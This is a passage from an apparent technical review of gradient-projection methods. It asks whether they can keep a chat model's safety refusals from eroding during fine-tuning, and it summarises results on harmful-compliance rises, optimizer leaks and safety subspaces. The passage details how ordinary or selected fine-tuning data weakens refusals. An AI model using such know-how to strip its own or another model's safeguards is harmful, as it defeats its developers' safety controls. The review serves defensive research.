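| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
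| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
| Compliant answers to harmful requests | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

When all the weights could change, the overlap score separated most of the harmful datasets from the harmless ones. The two sets of bad advice scored about the same as the openly harmful data, and the summaries, random Alpaca examples and mathematics problems scored lower.

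The selected Alpaca examples were an exception. Earlier researchers had used gradient matching to pick examples that look harmless but weaken refusals. These examples raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models, but their overlap scores were not clearly different from those of harmless data. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random compression added noise, or that Alpaca is more varied than the other datasets.

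The score also did not clearly track harmfulness under LoRA. The paper's hypothesis is that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which makes a Fisher matrix computed before fine-tuning less reliable. If so, the score is least useful for one of the most common fine-tuning methods.

Not every run weakened the refusals. Llama's harmfulness score was 1.11 before LoRA training and 1.10 after it, both for the summaries and for the mathematics problems, although Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. This agrees with Heimann and Jacob's result for Llama. LoRA training on the same 100 problems raised Qwen's score from 1.24 to 3.63, so the damage depends heavily on the model.

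These experiments do not test whether curvature turns training toward the sensitive directions. The overlap score depends on the final parameters and would be just as high if the gradient had pointed into the sensitive directions from the first step. Springer and colleagues report neither the initial overlap nor γ, and they do not check whether the protected loss grows as t⁴. They say the necessary curvature analysis requires too much computation. That is true of the full Hessian, but the third property needs only the product Cg, which can be estimated from the difference between the gradients at two nearby points.

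### Updates that are aligned from the first step

Peng and colleagues measured the initial overlap in image classifiers. They trained three networks of different designs on ten CIFAR-100 classes and then on ten others, without any protection. Right after the old task, they estimated the distribution of the Hessian's curvature and compared the first update on the new task with the Hessian's eigenvectors. Nearly 10% of the update's squared length lay in the sharpest 0.06% of directions, compared with about 0.06% expected for a random update.

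They call this adversarial alignment, because the update behaves like an attack on the most fragile part of what the network has learned. ("Alignment" here refers only to the directions of vectors.) Their measure of it compares the curvature along an update r with the average curvature over all n directions:

α = n × rᵀHr / (tr(H) × |r|²)

Here H is the Hessian of the old loss and tr(H) is the sum of its eigenvalues. A random update has an α of about 1. If 6 of 10,000 directions have a curvature of 1 and the rest have none, the average curvature is 0.0006. The curvature along an update with 10% of its squared length in those six directions is 0.1, so α is 0.1/0.0006, or about 167.

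In the trained networks α was around 1,000. If the old task ended at a minimum, its loss rises by about

½ × α × |r|² × average curvature

so an update of the same length in a random direction would have done about a thousandth of the damage. When Peng and colleagues replaced the updates with random ones, the old loss indeed barely changed.

The first-order prediction, based on the old loss gradient, missed most of the forgetting and sometimes predicted an improvement. The second-order prediction matched the rise in the old loss much better, especially in the early steps. Projecting out the old loss gradient, which nearly vanishes after thorough training, would therefore have prevented little of the forgetting.

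Similarity between the old and new data cannot fully explain the alignment. Peng and colleagues still found it when the old task was image classification and the new one was sentiment analysis of English sentences. They also found it when the new task used the old handwritten digits, after removing correlations between pixels and then applying a random rotation in the space of all pixel values.

### How low-rank weights cause the alignment

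The weights learned on an old task affect the gradient on a new one. Suppose a network has 100 hidden units and one output, and after training on the old task the output depends only on the first hidden unit. When training on the new task begins, backpropagation multiplies the error by the output weights, which are zero for the other 99 units. Among the weights leading into the hidden units, the gradient therefore changes only those leading into the first unit, which are also the only ones that affect the old output. The gradient for this layer has all of its squared length in those weights, compared with about 1% for a random change.

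Real weights are rarely exactly zero, but training tends to make weight matrices approximately low-rank, so they pass signals strongly in only a few directions. A layer's gradient depends on the weights of the earlier layers, which pass features forward, and the weights of the later layers, which pass errors back. The old outputs' sensitivity to that layer depends on the same weights. The new gradient and the old task's sensitive directions therefore tend to fall in the same small subspace.

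Peng and colleagues prove a version of this for deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear functions between them. They assume that the network has learned the old task almost perfectly, with a penalty on large weights, and that the new inputs are a random rotation of the old ones. At the first step, α is then at least about

n / (2mR)

where n is the number of parameters, m is the width of the layers and R is an effective rank. R roughly counts the directions that matter in the old task's relation between inputs and outputs, and for a network of one layer it equals m.

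For example, if the layers are 784 units wide and the old task has ten equally important directions, the bound is about 78 with two layers and about 157 with four. With one layer it is only ½, so the theory predicts no special alignment. Experiments on linear digit classifiers confirmed the jump between one layer and two.

The proof covers only the first step and only linear networks. In nonlinear networks the low-rank explanation is still a conjecture, though an experiment with spectral regularization gives it some support. This penalty pushes the singular values of each weight matrix closer together, so more directions carry signals. Peng and colleagues found that it reduced the alignment.

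### Projecting on the output side as well

Gradient projection memory and Adam-NSCL truncate the subspace they protect, so they protect the old inputs to each layer only approximately, and some alignment can remain. Peng and colleagues found that Adam-NSCL lowered α from about 1,000 to about 100, so its updates were still roughly a hundred times as damaging as random ones of the same length.

Much of the remaining alignment comes from the early layers. The inputs to the first layer vary in many directions, and the projection has to leave some of these free for new learning. In the example with 100 hidden units, the projection restricts which incoming weights of the first unit can change, but all the remaining change still occurs in that unit because only that unit receives an error signal.

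Peng and colleagues therefore project on the output side of each weight matrix too, a method they call backGP. It identifies the main directions of the old loss's gradients with respect to the layer's outputs and removes those directions from the update:

G' = (I − BBᵀ) G (I − MMᵀ)

Here G is the layer's gradient, I is the identity matrix, the columns of M are the protected input directions, and the columns of B are the protected output directions. In the example, B would contain the first hidden unit and the projection would remove the layer's entire gradient, so the network could at first learn only through its output weights. This case is extreme, but it shows how output-side protection can restrict learning. In the main experiments, Peng and colleagues combined output-side protection with spectral regularization, which helps the network keep learning.

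The table gives their results for ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks. Accuracies are in percent and backward transfer is in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy just after each task | Final accuracy | Backward transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient projection memory | 88.08 | 69.95 | −18.14 |
| With spectral regularization | 92.45 | 77.56 | −14.89 |
| With both additions | 90.10 | 89.75 | −0.35 |
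| Adam-NSCL | 89.28 | 76.03 | −13.95 |
| With spectral regularization | 93.10 | 82.93 | −10.71 |
| With both additions | 91.18 | 90.30 | −0.93 |

Output-side projection removed nearly all forgetting but reduced accuracy on new tasks by about two points. Compared with spectral regularization alone, it improved backward transfer by 8.1 points and final accuracy by 5.9 points on average across three projection methods and three benchmarks.

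The forgetting under plain gradient projection memory is surprising, because Saha and colleagues, who introduced the method, reported almost none. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, they reported an average accuracy of 72.48% and a backward transfer of zero to two decimal places, using a five-layer AlexNet. They also reported zero backward transfer for a reduced ResNet18 on 20 tasks from miniImageNet. Peng and colleagues list the 72.48% under 20 tasks, but it came from ten, so it is fairer to compare it with their own ten-task run. In that run, ConvNeXt-Tiny's accuracy averaged 86.77% just after learning each task and 76.79% at the end.

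The modern network lost about ten points and still finished ahead of AlexNet. Both results can be correct, since AlexNet learned less from each new task and had less to lose. The networks differ in many ways, so this comparison cannot show that output-side alignment caused the difference.

The measurements of α are better evidence. In the ten-task experiment with Adam-NSCL, output-side projection lowered α further, while the size of the updates and the average curvature of the old losses stayed the same or rose. So of the three factors in the forgetting formula, only the alignment α can explain the improvement.

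### Is the start orthogonal or not?

The two accounts differ on the first step. Springer and colleagues assume that the training gradient has almost no component in the sensitive directions. Peng and colleagues found 10% of its squared length there, which makes that component about 32% as long as the whole update. With an overlap this large, the protected loss grows as t² from the beginning, so the damage can be explained without any turning.

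This does not refute the assumption for language models, because Peng and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on image tasks, while a chat model has gone through long pretraining and separate safety training. But there is also reason to doubt that safety has its own directions in language models. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* reports that safety behavior does not sit in linear subspaces of the weights that can be separated from general-purpose learning. If harmless fine-tuning uses the same directions as safety, its gradient is unlikely to start out almost orthogonal to them.

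Updates can also overlap with the sensitive directions at first and then turn further toward them. When both tasks used images, Peng and colleagues saw the alignment α rise further during the early steps, but it did not rise when the new task was sentiment analysis. They suspect the rise comes from a process like power iteration, in which repeated multiplication by a matrix turns a vector toward the matrix's top eigenvectors. They expect the alignment to fall eventually, because learning new features raises the rank of the weights.

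*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes instead that later fine-tuning partly undoes safety training by following a persistent direction that early training established. If so, a frozen projection would work well, since the harmful direction would hardly change.

Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by recording how far a language model moves along its original sensitive directions at each step of ordinary fine-tuning. Movement that grows in proportion to the number of steps would indicate that the updates overlapped those directions from the start, while movement that grows with the square of that number would indicate that training is turning toward them. A fixed projection that covers all those directions would block both kinds of movement, and would fail only if the sensitive directions themselves changed.

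### Where safety curvature moves during harmless fine-tuning

*When Safety Routing Breaks* measures how fine-tuning an aligned chat model on 100 harmless examples changes the sensitivity of its refusals. Before fine-tuning, the model complies with almost no harmful requests. The paper computes a Fisher matrix for each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning, using 100 harmful prompts with refusals as targets, and takes the largest eigenvalue as the measure of sharpness. For comparison, it makes the same measurement with science questions on a separate model trained to answer them.

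The biggest change was in the last layer's down-projection, the matrix that writes the feed-forward block's output into the model's main stream of activations. Its sharpness for refusals rose by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for the science questions in the comparison model. Sharpness for refusals fell in the middle layers. Across the models and datasets tested, compliance with harmful requests rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on the science questions fell by only about 10%.

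Fine-tuning on examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety weakened refusals about as much as fine-tuning on random examples or on those that conflicted most. Avoiding visible gradient conflict was therefore not enough to protect the behavior, which is consistent with both curvature accounts.

The model could still recognize harmful requests. Decoding its intermediate activations as if they were final ones showed that the refusal signal still grew through the later layers, but a stronger compliance signal now overtook it. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting each response with a fixed refusal phrase halved the rate of harmful compliance without any training. The paper concludes that fine-tuning disrupts how the last layers turn recognition into refusal.

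LoRA and a training method that seeks flat regions of the loss both reduced the early damage, but they helped less when there was more data. LoRA's effect may partly explain why some of Llama's LoRA runs in the table above showed no rise in harmfulness.

The jump in sharpness suggests that a Fisher matrix measured before fine-tuning can badly underestimate how fragile the last layer will become. If developers protect only the directions with the largest eigenvalues at the start, they may miss others that matter later.

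But the rise may partly result from the lost refusals rather than cause them. The Fisher matrix here is computed from the squared gradients of fixed refusal targets. These gradients grow as the model assigns lower probability to the refusals, even if its outputs are as sensitive to the parameters as before. If the error on the target tokens grew by a factor of about 3.3, that alone would multiply the eigenvalues by 11. The larger error would not by itself explain why the middle layers became flatter.

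An eigenvalue can also grow without the sensitive direction moving. If the last layer became 11 times as sharp along a direction that the projection already removes, the projection would still prevent movement along it. Whether a frozen projection would miss the change depends on how far the eigenvectors rotated, which the sharpness measurements do not include.

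## What slips past the projection in real training?

Some errors get past the projection even when the steps are too small for curvature to matter. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the projected gradient and turn it back toward the protected directions. A protected gradient measured on a small batch points slightly the wrong way, and the stored examples may leave out part of the behavior. These errors are first-order, so taking smaller steps over the same distance mostly doesn't remove them.

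### Adam rescales the step after the projection

Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It then changes the parameter by −ηm/√v, with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. Because of the division, parameters with small gradients move about as far in each step as parameters with large gradients.

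If developers project the gradient before passing it to Adam, Adam's rescaling of each entry can undo part of the projection. Suppose the protected gradient p is (1, 1) and the projected gradient is (1, −1). If Adam multiplies the two entries by 1 and 0.1, the result is (1, −0.1), whose dot product with p is 0.9. The step therefore lowers the protected loss by 0.9η. If the two factors were swapped, the loss would rise by the same amount. Over N steps with constant factors, the change is 0.9ηN, so taking smaller steps over the same total distance doesn't reduce it.

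The leak depends on how uneven the scaling is. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) splits the scaling factors into their mean and their deviations from it. The mean only changes the length of the step, so the leak comes from the deviations. It is at most the size of the largest deviation times the lengths of m and the protected direction. In the example, the mean is 0.55, the deviations are 0.45 in size and both vectors have length √2, so the limit is 0.45 × √2 × √2 = 0.9, which equals the actual leak.

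*ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updating models that plan a car's path, found that in a training run with AdamW, less than a millionth of the projected gradient lay in the protected subspace, but 10.4% of the resulting update to one group of matrices did. In a comparison of optimizers, plain SGD kept the update outside the subspace, up to rounding error. Projection reduced the drift in the old outputs to 24% of its level without projection under SGD, but only to 55% under Adam.

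The component that gets past the projection can also be small. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) projected a single direction per weight matrix out of the LoRA updates. After training with AdamW, the alignment between the weight change and that direction was at most 0.061 across 196 matrices, on a scale where 1 is complete alignment. Each matrix is large and has only one protected direction, so rescaling a step is unlikely to turn it far toward that direction.

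Chavan, Sareen and colleagues tested the opposite extreme in *Towards Continual Learning* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on eight examples for 60 steps and protected the top 99% of each weight matrix's singular directions on both the input and output sides. This left about 0.01% of the dimensions free in a square matrix and up to roughly 1% in a rectangular one. Every version of the method fitted the eight examples almost perfectly, so the comparison isolates the side effects. The table shows the rise in loss on unrelated sentences.

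| What the developers project | Share of weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on unrelated text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 98% | 13.0 |
| The gradient, before Adam | 69% | 0.72 |
| The gradient and Adam's update | 0% | 3.28 |
| Adam's update only | 0% | 0.13 |

Projecting the gradient prevented most of the damage even though 69% of the weight change leaked. Projecting both removed the leak but did more damage, so the size of the leak alone does not predict the harm. The last two rows differ only in what enters Adam's averages. If only the projected gradient enters them, v becomes small, and Adam probably enlarges the remaining steps.

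### When Adam cancels a partial projection

*Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* isolates the effect of a small v. The projection in the paper removes only a fraction α of the gradient's component along each protected direction. With α at 0.5, both that component and √v along the same direction are halved. Adam divides the component by √v, so if the direction lines up with a single parameter, the step is as large as it was without projection.

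The effective learning rate in the protected directions is predicted to be higher by a factor of 1/(1 − α). For α = 0.5 the predicted factor is 2.0, and the factor measured in the language model described earlier was 2.14. On the same eight kinds of text, the forgetting score was 12.6 without protection, 11.0 when both averages, m and v, used the projected gradient, and 9.1 when m used the projected gradient and v used the full gradient.

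The division doesn't explain the whole difference, because separating the two gradients also improved the score by 0.9 under SGD with momentum, which has no such division. When successive kinds of text had strongly overlapping gradients, separation at a fixed α scored 14.1, worse than the 13.2 without protection.

### Momentum and weight decay

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones. If every gradient in the average is orthogonal to the same frozen direction, so is the average. *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) makes this argument for a projection that stays fixed within each task, but does not claim exact preservation, because AdamW then rescales the average. The argument also requires clearing the average before the projection begins. *Nested Learning* (2025) gives the weight of a gradient from i steps ago as βⁱ(1 − β), where β is usually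 0.9. An unprojected gradient left in the average therefore takes 44 steps to fade to 1% of its initial weight, and it causes some damage in the meantime.

Momentum causes more trouble when developers recompute the protected direction at every step, because the older gradients in the average are orthogonal to earlier directions, not the current one. With β at 0.9, the average is about nine steps out of date. On the earlier parabola, each recomputed step of size s lowered the protected output by s²/2 without momentum. With momentum, once the average has settled, each step lowers it by about 9.5s², or 19 times as much. The total drift over a given distance is still proportional to the step size, so smaller steps reduce this error.

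Smaller steps do not reduce the error from weight decay, which multiplies every parameter by a number slightly less than one at each step. Suppose a linear model has weights (3, 1) and a protected input (1, 2), so its output is 5. At a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, 10,000 steps of AdamW shrink the weights by 2%. The output falls to 4.9 even if every gradient step is orthogonal to the input. The orthogonal version of AdamW in *Learning from Streaming Video with Orthogonal Gradients* (2025) projects the gradient but applies the decay separately.

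Developers can remove all of these leaks by projecting the complete update, after rescaling, momentum and weight decay. In the first example, this turns (1, −0.1) into (0.55, −0.55), which is orthogonal to (1, 1). But projecting only at the end may raise the training loss. If the gradient is (2, 1) and Adam's factors are 0.1 and 1, the rescaled gradient is (0.2, 1), and projecting it gives (−0.4, 0.4). Its dot product with the original gradient is −0.4, so the step raises the loss to first order. Without momentum and weight decay, also projecting the gradient before rescaling prevents this.

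When the protection covers the inputs to a layer, developers can instead change the scaling. *Subspace Networks* (2025) modifies AdamW to scale all the weights in a row by the same factor. If a row of the update gives zero on a stored input, it still gives zero after this scaling. In that paper, the weights start inside the allowed subspace, so shrinking them through weight decay is harmless. The weights of a model with behavior to protect do not start there, so developers still need to project the weight decay or switch it off.

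### Orthogonal natural gradients

Adam's rescaling is a simple form of preconditioning, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix to get a better step. Natural gradient descent preconditions with the inverse of the Fisher matrix. *ONG* (Yadav, Mendoza and Korrapati, 2025) combined natural gradient descent with OGD to train a small network on 15 digit tasks, and the results were much worse than with OGD alone.

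| Method | Final accuracy, permuted digits | Forgetting, permuted digits | Final accuracy, rotated digits | Forgetting, rotated digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OGD | 82.7% | 4.2 | 77.7% | 16.1 |
| ONG | 32.5% | 58.7 | 69.1% | 28.7 |

The 4.2 figure looks too low, since OGD's accuracy on the first permuted task ended at 38.9%, but the gap in final accuracy is large either way.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that Fisher preconditioning and ordinary orthogonal projection are fundamentally in tension. The cause may be more specific: their algorithm, ONG, preconditions the output gradients before storing them. It also preconditions the new gradient before projecting it, but that order is correct. Suppose an output gradient is (1, 1) and preconditioning turns it into (1, 0.1). The step (0.1, −1) is orthogonal to the stored vector, but its dot product with the true output gradient is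 −0.9, so the method protects the wrong direction. ONG also learned the last task better than OGD did, with 96.4% accuracy against 93.4% on permuted digits, so larger steps may have added to the forgetting.

Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026) build the Fisher matrices into the projection in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*. Their method beat OGD on four of five image benchmarks and did poorly on permuted digits. However, their formula makes the step exactly orthogonal to the protected directions only in special cases, such as when the new task's Fisher matrix is the identity. The benchmarks therefore show that Fisher information can help, but they don't test exact orthogonality.

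### Errors in the protected gradient

Even plain SGD has to estimate the protected gradient. Suppose the true gradient is p, but a small batch gives p + e. The projected gradient g' is orthogonal to p + e, so g'·p = −g'·e, and the step −ηg' changes the protected loss by ηg'·e.

How these changes add up depends on whether the error is consistent. If g'·e averages b, the drift after N steps is ηbN. If it averages zero and varies independently from step to step with a typical size of σ, the changes partly cancel and the drift is typically ησ√N. At a learning rate of 0.00002, with b and σ both 0.5, a run of 10,000 steps drifts by 0.1 in the consistent case and about 0.001 in the random one. If the learning rate is ten times smaller and the run has ten times as many steps, the consistent drift is still 0.1, but the random drift falls by a factor of about three.

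A direction measured once on a small batch has a consistent error because training reuses the same e at every step. Drawing a new batch each time, as A-GEM does, makes the sampling error more random but can't correct bias in the stored examples.

Fresh batches also leave a consistent error of their own, because the projection formula is not linear in p. In a model with many parameters, random noise e is usually almost orthogonal to both g and p. Substituting p + e into the formula then gives

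g'·p ≈ (g·p) × |e|² / (|p|² + |e|²)

The fraction is the share of the original conflict that survives. If the noise has the same length as the true gradient, half the conflict remains, always with the same sign. Using four times as many examples per batch would cut the squared noise to a quarter and the surviving share to 20%. *Parameter-Efficient Subspace Optimization for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) assumes a bound on a similar gap in its convergence proof, between the average projection of a noisy gradient and the projection of the true one.

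Low-rank truncation is consistent too, since the projection leaves out the same directions at every step. Choosing the free directions differently can help. The method in *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* reduced forgetting by 0.4 to 2.6 points compared with Adam-NSCL, though it also trained the network to match its earlier outputs.

### Averages over many tasks, and memory against test data

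As the earlier malware example showed, averaging the protected gradients can hide damage to one task. Chaudhry and colleagues trained models with GEM and A-GEM on 17 tasks in a single pass. They measured worst-case forgetting, the largest drop on any single task, on both the stored examples and separate test images.

On permuted digits, with 250 stored images per task, the worst drop on the stored images was zero for GEM and 0.8 percentage points for A-GEM. On CIFAR-100, with 65 stored images per task, the worst drop was 5 points for GEM and 15 for A-GEM. GEM's separate constraint for each task therefore protected the worst-affected task much better, as intended.

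On CIFAR-100 test images, however, GEM's advantage almost disappeared, with a worst drop of 14 points compared with 15 for A-GEM. On the digits, too, A-GEM did worse on test images, where its worst drop was 13 points compared with 0.8 on stored images. Chaudhry and colleagues caution that generalization error confounds the test results. A network can fit its few stored images unusually well because it repeatedly uses them to correct its updates.

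A variant of GEM enforces its constraint for only one randomly chosen old task at each step. On CIFAR-100, this variant had an average accuracy of 56.2% and forgetting of 12 points, compared with 61.2% and 6 points for full GEM and 62.3% and 7 points for A-GEM. Sampling one task leaves the others unprotected on that step, and later steps did not make up for it.

### The spillover theorem

The gap between stored and test images raises the question of when training on some inputs must change the outputs on others. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove a lower bound on this change, which they call spillover. Their proof covers ordinary gradient descent on a few examples with a squared-error loss, in the lazy regime.

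Their tangent space is the set of all combinations of the output gradients on the fine-tuning examples. The overlap γ measures how strongly movement in this space affects the other inputs: any movement of length one changes their outputs by an average squared amount of at least γ². The argument has three steps:

1. Gradient descent changes the parameters by adding up multiples of the fine-tuning examples' output gradients, so the total displacement stays almost entirely in the tangent space.
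2. To remove the initial errors on those examples, the parameters must move at least a certain distance. If the errors have a combined length of |r| and σ is the largest singular value of the matrix of output gradients, the distance is at least about |r|/σ.
3. A displacement of that length in the tangent space changes the other outputs by an average squared amount of at least about γ²|r|²/σ².

The theorem gives this bound up to a constant factor. For example, suppose gradient descent raises a linear model's output on the input (1, 0) by 2, which moves the weights by (2, 0). If the square of the first entry averages 0.25 over the other inputs, then γ² is 0.25 and the squared change in the model's output on those inputs averages 1.

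Keeping the parameters close to their starting point doesn't prevent spillover, because fitting the new examples requires some movement in the tangent space. Awasthi and colleagues confirmed this in linear models and in a small network with one attention layer. Penalizing movement away from the starting weights reduced that movement, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large. Distance between inputs predicted spillover poorly, and in one test the outputs changed more for inputs further from the fine-tuning examples.

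The theorem's bound weakens as the number of fine-tuning examples grows, because γ depends on the least harmful direction in the tangent space. The theorem also requires the output gradients to change slowly. The experiments used small models and synthetic data, and Awasthi and colleagues say that explaining safety failures in real language models needs further testing.

The theorem covers training without projection, but a linear model shows the effect of adding it. Suppose the stored refusal has the input (0, 1), and the new training must raise the output on (1, 1) by 2. Without projection, the weights move by (1, 1), which changes the stored refusal's output by 1. With projection, they move by (2, 0), and the stored refusal's output doesn't change.

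Projection can reduce or increase the change to refusals that the developers did not store. It reduces the change from 1.5 to 1 for the input (0.5, 1), which is close to the stored one, but increases it from 1.5 to 2 for (1, 0.5). The model has to move further along the directions that remain free, so any unstored refusal that depends on those directions changes more.

### Does safety have its own subspace?

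Coverage would be easier if all refusals depended on a small subspace that ordinary tasks hardly used. Defenses such as Safe LoRA and SaLoRA try to find such a subspace from the weight changes that safety or alignment training produced. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* tests, in five Llama and Qwen models, whether these subspaces are specific to safety.

The candidate subspace consists of the top singular directions of the difference between the aligned model's weights and the base model's. One experiment fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 mathematics problems or on 4,000 harmful answers and kept only the part of each weight change inside the subspace. The subspace contained about the same share of the squared length of harmful and useful changes, and no more than a random subspace of the same size did. But keeping its directions improved mathematics performance more than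 keeping random directions did, and also increased harmfulness more.

Another experiment mixed harmful answers into the mathematics data, making up 20% of the total, and removed the part of the weight change inside the subspace. Harmfulness and mathematics performance fell together. Removing alignment directions reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random ones, but it reduced mathematics performance faster. Harmfulness was no easier to separate from mathematics performance in individual layers, or in a model whose safety training used only direct preference optimization.

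The paper then compared the main directions of different weight changes. The strongest overlap was between the useful and harmful changes. This is evidence against a separate safety subspace, which alignment training and harmful fine-tuning should both change, in opposite ways. The last test compared activations, the values inside the network, on useful prompts and two sets of harmful ones. Activations on the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those on the useful prompts.

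Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction in their activations. This is compatible with the overlap results, because those compare the directions that account for most of the activations' squared length, and a direction can control refusals while contributing little to that total. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) works with gradients rather than activations. It trains models to stop refusing harmless requests and removes from each update the part that lies in a refusal subspace.

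The evidence against a separate safety subspace is strongest for subspaces taken from differences in weights. A projection that uses the gradients of stored refusals doesn't require a separate subspace. It blocks movement along those gradients even when learning mathematics would also move the weights along them. Such overlap makes mathematics harder to learn, but it doesn't make the protection less exact. The removal experiment may overstate this difficulty, because it cut directions out of a finished weight change, whereas a model trained under projection might learn the same mathematics through other weight changes.

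## Do continual-learning methods keep old tasks intact?

On small image benchmarks, gradient projection usually prevents much of the forgetting that plain training causes, but rarely all of it. Rehearsal, which mixes stored examples of the old tasks into the new training data, usually works at least as well. GEM and A-GEM, which project against loss gradients, fail almost completely when the model must choose among the classes of all tasks without a task label for each image. The longest tests run for hundreds of thousands of steps, but none covers more than about 20 tasks, and accuracy on the oldest tasks is often still falling when the tests end.

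Most of these results date from 2018 to 2020, which is old for this field. The digit classifier in the main OGD experiments has about 90,000 parameters. The ConvNeXt results in an earlier section showed that a method that prevents almost all forgetting on a small network can allow a good deal of it on a modern one.

### Orthogonal gradient descent on five digit tasks

Farajtabar and colleagues trained the classifier on five tasks in a row, with five epochs on each, batches of 10 images and a learning rate of 0.001. OGD stored 200 gradients and A-GEM stored 200 images. Each gradient has about 90,000 entries and each image has 784, so OGD stored much more data. The table gives the percent accuracy after the last task. Joint training means training on the data from all tasks so far.

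| Method | Permuted digits, first task | Permuted digits, average | Rotated digits, first task | Rotated digits, average | Split digits, first task | Split digits, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain SGD | 60.6 | 79.6 | 62.9 | 83.4 | 88.2 | 94.3 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 64.5 | 80.6 | 61.9 | 83.5 | 90.2 | 94.8 |
| A-GEM | 85.5 | 89.4 | 72.6 | 87.3 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
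| OGD | 79.5 | 88.4 | 75.6 | 88.3 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| Joint training | 93.2 | 91.1 | 92.1 | 93.1 | 99.6 | 99.1 |

On the first permuted task, OGD closed a little over half of the gap between plain SGD and joint training, and A-GEM closed about three quarters. OGD did slightly better than A-GEM on the rotated digits, where the rotation changed by 10 degrees from one task to the next. These results depend heavily on how similar the tasks are. Farajtabar and colleagues report that every method failed considerably when they rotated the digits by more than 90 degrees.

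OGD's best result came from the split digits, where each task is to tell two digits apart and has its own output layer. Plain SGD forgot little on this benchmark, so there was less forgetting to prevent. A-GEM's average was slightly lower than plain SGD's. OGD kept its lead when the researchers assigned the digits to tasks in three other ways.

Storing more gradients reduced forgetting. In a test with two rotated tasks, accuracy on the first task after training on the second was 76.4% with 20 stored gradients, 82.9% with 200 and 87.1% with 2,000. Some of the forgetting in the table therefore comes from protecting too few examples, which smaller steps would not fix.

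The learning rate also matters. Farajtabar and colleagues chose 0.001 because lower rates did not improve results further, and they warn that OGD sometimes does worse than A-GEM at large rates. One would expect this when the stored gradient directions stay fixed as the weights change, and it agrees with the earlier comparison of high and low rates on rotated digits.

They also say that training for more epochs changes the accuracies little and does not change how the methods rank. To check this, they trained on two permuted tasks for 20, 40, 80 and 120 epochs each. OGD and A-GEM stayed competitive throughout, while the first-task accuracy of plain SGD and elastic weight consolidation rose at first and then dropped. With about 60,000 images per task, 120 epochs is roughly 700,000 steps on the second task.

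### GEM and A-GEM in a single pass

The A-GEM experiments have more tasks and less training on each. Chaudhry and colleagues divided each dataset into 20 tasks and used the first three only to choose settings such as the learning rate. The model then learned the other 17 in order, seeing each training example once. Researchers had usually tuned the settings by running through the whole sequence many times, which defeats the purpose of a test where old data is supposed to be unavailable.

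Each task took 5,500 updates on permuted digits and 250 on CIFAR-100. The table gives average accuracy in percent after the last task, and forgetting in percentage points.

| Method | Permuted digits, accuracy | Permuted digits, forgetting | CIFAR-100, accuracy | CIFAR-100, forgetting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain SGD | 47.9 | 51 | 42.9 | 25 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 68.3 | 29 | 42.4 | 26 |
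| GEM | 89.5 | 6 | 61.2 | 6 |
| A-GEM | 89.1 | 6 | 62.3 | 7 |
| Progressive networks | 93.5 | 0 | 59.2 | 0 |
| Joint training | 95.3 | – | 68.3 | – |

Progressive networks add a new set of parameters for each task and never change the old ones, so they forget nothing. On CIFAR-100 they still performed worse than A-GEM, because their new parameters learned less from the 2,500 images in each task.

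A low forgetting score can also mean that the model learned little in the first place. On a benchmark of animal photographs, forgetting was 4 points for plain SGD and 5 for A-GEM, but final accuracy was 30.3% for SGD and 44.0% for A-GEM. Joint training reached 64.8%, so most of the gap between A-GEM and joint training has some cause other than forgetting.

Chaudhry and colleagues also counted how often the new gradient violated each method's constraint. As tasks accumulated, it violated GEM's at almost every step, while A-GEM's count levelled off much lower. GEM checks every old task separately, so a conflict with any one of them counts as a violation. If each of 16 old tasks conflicted with the new gradient half the time, independently of the others, GEM would leave only one step in 65,536 unchanged.

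A-GEM altered far fewer steps than GEM and forgot about as little on average. It was also faster. The paper reports a speedup of about 100 times, but its timings show about 7 times on the digits (477 seconds against 3,442) and about 12 times on CIFAR-100 (449 seconds against 5,238).

### Rehearsal against projection

When Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed GEM, they dismissed rehearsal because they thought a model would obviously overfit the few stored examples. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (2019). Their rehearsal method combines 10 new images with 10 stored ones in each batch and takes an ordinary gradient step.

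The table compares the two methods' average accuracy, in percent, after a single pass through the tasks. It shows results with one stored image per class and with the largest number tested, which was 10 for the birds, 13 for CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet, and 15 for the digits.

| Benchmark | No protection | A-GEM, one image | Rehearsal, one image | A-GEM, most images | Rehearsal, most images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
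| Permuted digits | 53.5 | 62.1 | 70.2 | 66.0 | 79.4 |
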